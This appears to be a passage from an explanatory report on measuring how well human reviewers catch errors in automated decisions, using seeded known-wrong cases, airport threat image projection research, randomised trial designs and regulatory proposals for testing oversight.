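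Re-checking live cases gives an imprecise estimate of the catch rate, because missed errors make up a small share of confirmed decisions. The 6 errors in 60 confirmed cases are consistent with about 30 to 130 missed errors in the month, and so with a catch rate of about 42% to 76%. Seeded errors, which are known-wrong cases slipped into the queue, avoid this problem because the tester knows how many there are.

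Airports have long used seeded errors, a method called threat image projection. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. The method also counteracts people's tendency to miss things they rarely see.

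Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million projected threat images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 100 images per screener were enough to tell good screeners from poor ones with a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. As average catch rates rose past 90%, the number needed grew from 93 to 189, because nearly everyone was scoring close to the maximum.

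They then compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79% of these items. The odds of finding an item were nearly 50% higher for a screener whose projection score was one standard deviation above average, which would raise the chance from 79% to about 85%. Performance on seeded errors can therefore predict performance on real ones. But screeners caught a larger share of the projected items than of the real ones, so a score of 90% doesn't mean someone will find 90% of real threats.

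Projected items can also look fake, as when a bomb seems to pass through the solid heel of a shoe. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found such flaws in about one image in six. From a test with 83 screeners, they estimated that removing items that lined up oddly with the rest of the bag would raise the miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

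If the lender creates a test file by changing an applicant's income but not the payslips, a reviewer might flag it because the file looks odd, without having spotted the model's mistake. Real errors that the lender discovered later, with the identifying details changed, make better test cases. They should include mistakes that the explanation doesn't reveal, such as an outdated payment record, or the test will make the explanation seem more helpful than it is.

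The airport system did not record false alarms separately from other rejected bags, so Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate d′. To measure false alarms, the lender needs to seed cases known to be right as well, or re-check enough ordinary ones.

### How many seeded errors a test needs

Suppose the lender wants to know whether explanations raise the catch rate from 60% to 75%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise that large (80% power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false positive. The number of seeded errors for each version of the alert is approximately

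(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.60)² ≈ 150.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The lender would need far more cases to detect a smaller improvement, such as about 1,470 seeded errors for each version to detect a rise from 60% to 65%.

The formula treats every case as independent, but results from the same reviewer tend to be similar. If each reviewer judged 30 seeded errors with only one version of the alert, even a weak correlation of 0.05 between their results would raise the required number of cases from 150 to nearly 370. Having every reviewer use both versions, in random order, removes most of this problem.

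The total of 300 reviews is a lot for a small team. If 3% of the 800 monthly reviews contained seeded errors, the lender would need more than a year to reach 300. In dedicated sessions, 300 reviews at 12 minutes each would take only 60 hours, though people who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual.

A test of this size could show that the catch rate had risen, but it would be less informative about sensitivity. Even if each version were also tested on 600 right outputs, the test would measure the change in d′ only to within about 0.35 either way, which is enough to detect a large improvement but not a small one.

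### Seeding a live queue safely

A seeded case must never turn into a real decision. The lender's software should cancel it whatever the reviewer chooses, so no money goes out and no refusal reaches a credit agency. A hospital shouldn't plant false advice in a real patient's record, because a nurse might act on it before anyone could remove it. The hospital can use old records in separate sessions instead. Seeded cases also have to stay out of the fairness monitor and the model's training data.

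Reviewing seeded errors takes time away from real cases. At the lender, 24 seeded errors a month would take about five hours. Pausing them whenever the queue is long would protect applicants, but the lender would then learn nothing about its busiest hours, when reviewers probably miss the most. A small daily cap is a reasonable compromise.

Staff should know that some cases are seeded but not which ones, like the screeners at the airport Buser and colleagues studied. Managers also need to be careful about judging individuals by their scores. European rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise people for their scores. Buser and colleagues recommend that scores have a reliability of at least 0.8 if they are used for decisions that affect someone personally. Reaching that level took between 159 and 324 images per screener. If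 the lender's reviews needed similar numbers, a reviewer who saw 24 seeded errors a month would need 7 to 14 months before a manager could fairly act on the score.

The lender can also use seeded errors to train reviewers. Walter (2023), in *Human Oversight Done Right*, describes an experiment by Biermann, Horton and Walter in which people took advice from a biased algorithm. An explanation helped more of them recognise the bias but did not improve their decisions, while feedback on past decisions improved both. The lender could therefore tell reviewers after each seeded case whether they were right. During a trial, it should either give the same feedback with every version of the alert or wait until the end to give any. Otherwise, it might mistake the effect of the feedback for an effect of the explanation.

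Frequent feedback can also give reviewers false confidence. Buser and colleagues note that screeners who only ever see fictional threats projected into X-ray images may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no fictional item. A lender that reveals seeded cases immediately should tell reviewers that the remaining cases may contain real errors.

### Separating the alert from the explanation

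Before showing anyone an alert, the lender can run the monitor silently for a month. This shows how many alerts it would send, when they would arrive and whether the team could handle them. Reviewers can then try the alerts on old cases. If nothing goes badly wrong, the lender can move to a live trial that assigns cases at random to three arms:

1. No alert, so the case proceeds as it did before.
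2. An alert with the score and the case details.
3. The same alert with an explanation.

Comparing the first two arms gives the effect of the alert, and comparing the last two gives the effect of the explanation.

Suppose each arm has 1,000 cases, the software is wrong in 200 of them, and reviewers perform as in the earlier example:

| | No alert | Alert alone | Alert with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
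| Wrong outputs corrected | 0 | 120 | 150 |
| Right outputs overturned | 0 | 80 | 176 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 200 | 160 | 226 |

The alert alone reduces wrong decisions by a fifth, but adding the explanation results in more wrong decisions than having no alert. Compared with the alert alone, the explanation prevents 30 missed errors but adds 96 wrong overrides, so it is worth adding only if a missed error does more than 3.2 times as much harm as a wrong override, as it might in a hospital.

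In some settings, people in the first arm would find some errors even without an alert. Doctors, for example, diagnose many cases of sepsis unaided. A hospital also needs an ethics review before it withholds alerts for some patients. The case for withholding them is strongest before launch, when nobody yet knows whether the alerts help and patients without them get the usual care.

Reviewers may learn from explanations and apply what they learned to cases that have none, which would make the second and third arms look too similar. Assigning whole weeks or teams to one version reduces this problem but requires more cases. The trial should also last long enough for habits to settle. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who received recommendations needed less evidence in the last ten puzzles than in the first ten, while people who worked alone did not show this change. A one-day trial could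 miss a change like this.

Fairness alerts are too rare for this design, since a lender might get only a few in a year. The lender can instead run drills, replaying old decisions with an artificial gap between groups and timing how long staff take to find the cause and change the system. The total delay would also include the weeks or months the monitor may need to detect a gap.

### Results that should change the design or end the automation

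The lender should set its pass marks before the trial, while it has no result to defend. These are reasonable responses to the main ways an alert system can fail:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Many decisions take effect before anyone answers | Send fewer alerts, add reviewers or choose a safer default |
| The explanation changes c but not d′ | Remove the explanation and set the readiness to override by instruction |
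| Reviewers miss most seeded errors even with plenty of time | Give them evidence the model lacks |
| Review leaves costlier mistakes than the software alone | Stop counting review as a safeguard |
| Software with review does worse than staff without software | Stop automating these decisions |
| The gap in final decisions stays above the fairness limit | Change the model or cut-off, and suspend automation if that fails |

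A lender that finds review doesn't help could still keep the software and have its reviewers handle appeals instead, as long as the software alone is more accurate than the lender's staff and within the fairness limit. But if the lender approved the software only because it expected people to catch the errors, the finding removes the reason for the approval.

Many trials will be inconclusive. If the estimated effect of an explanation ranges from a useful gain to a serious loss, the lender has no good reason to pay for the explanation, and a plain alert is safer. The lender should also repeat the test after any major change to the model, the team or the workload, because the old result came from a different system.

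### Whether regulators should require such tests

While the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, Walter argued that providers of high-risk systems should have to test human oversight before approval. The simplest test would compare outcomes under oversight with what would have happened if nobody had intervened. If oversight failed to prevent harm or made it worse, nobody should rely on it. In The Parliament Magazine, Walter called for randomised controlled trials and proposed keeping a system out of use in its current form if oversight couldn't prevent its biases. Article 14 of the final Act requires that people can oversee high-risk systems effectively, but it doesn't prescribe a trial.

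Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare such tests with checklists. An auditor can quickly confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have had training on automation bias, but neither shows that anyone catches errors. Tests can show that, but they cost more, which would make them hardest for small firms to afford. They also need people who know how to run experiments, and may not carry over from one workplace to another. Without any concrete standard, a company can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one. The paper suggests combining checklists and tests, for example by requiring a test when a checklist gives no clear answer.

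How much work a test takes depends heavily on what the regulator asks for. A seeded test of the lender's two alert designs would take about 60 hours of reviewing, plus time to prepare the cases, which is modest for a system that decides 10,000 applications a month. Proving that an alert reduces deaths would take thousands of patients. A regulator could reasonably require seeded tests from every large deployer, and proof of fewer deaths only for systems whose mistakes can kill people.

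A company could also easily game a seeded test if it wrote its own seeds, since it could choose obvious errors. An independent body could supply the seeds or draw them from the company's confirmed past mistakes. It could also require companies to report the correct decisions their reviewers overrode as well as the errors they caught, because otherwise a company could pass by telling its reviewers to reject nearly everything.
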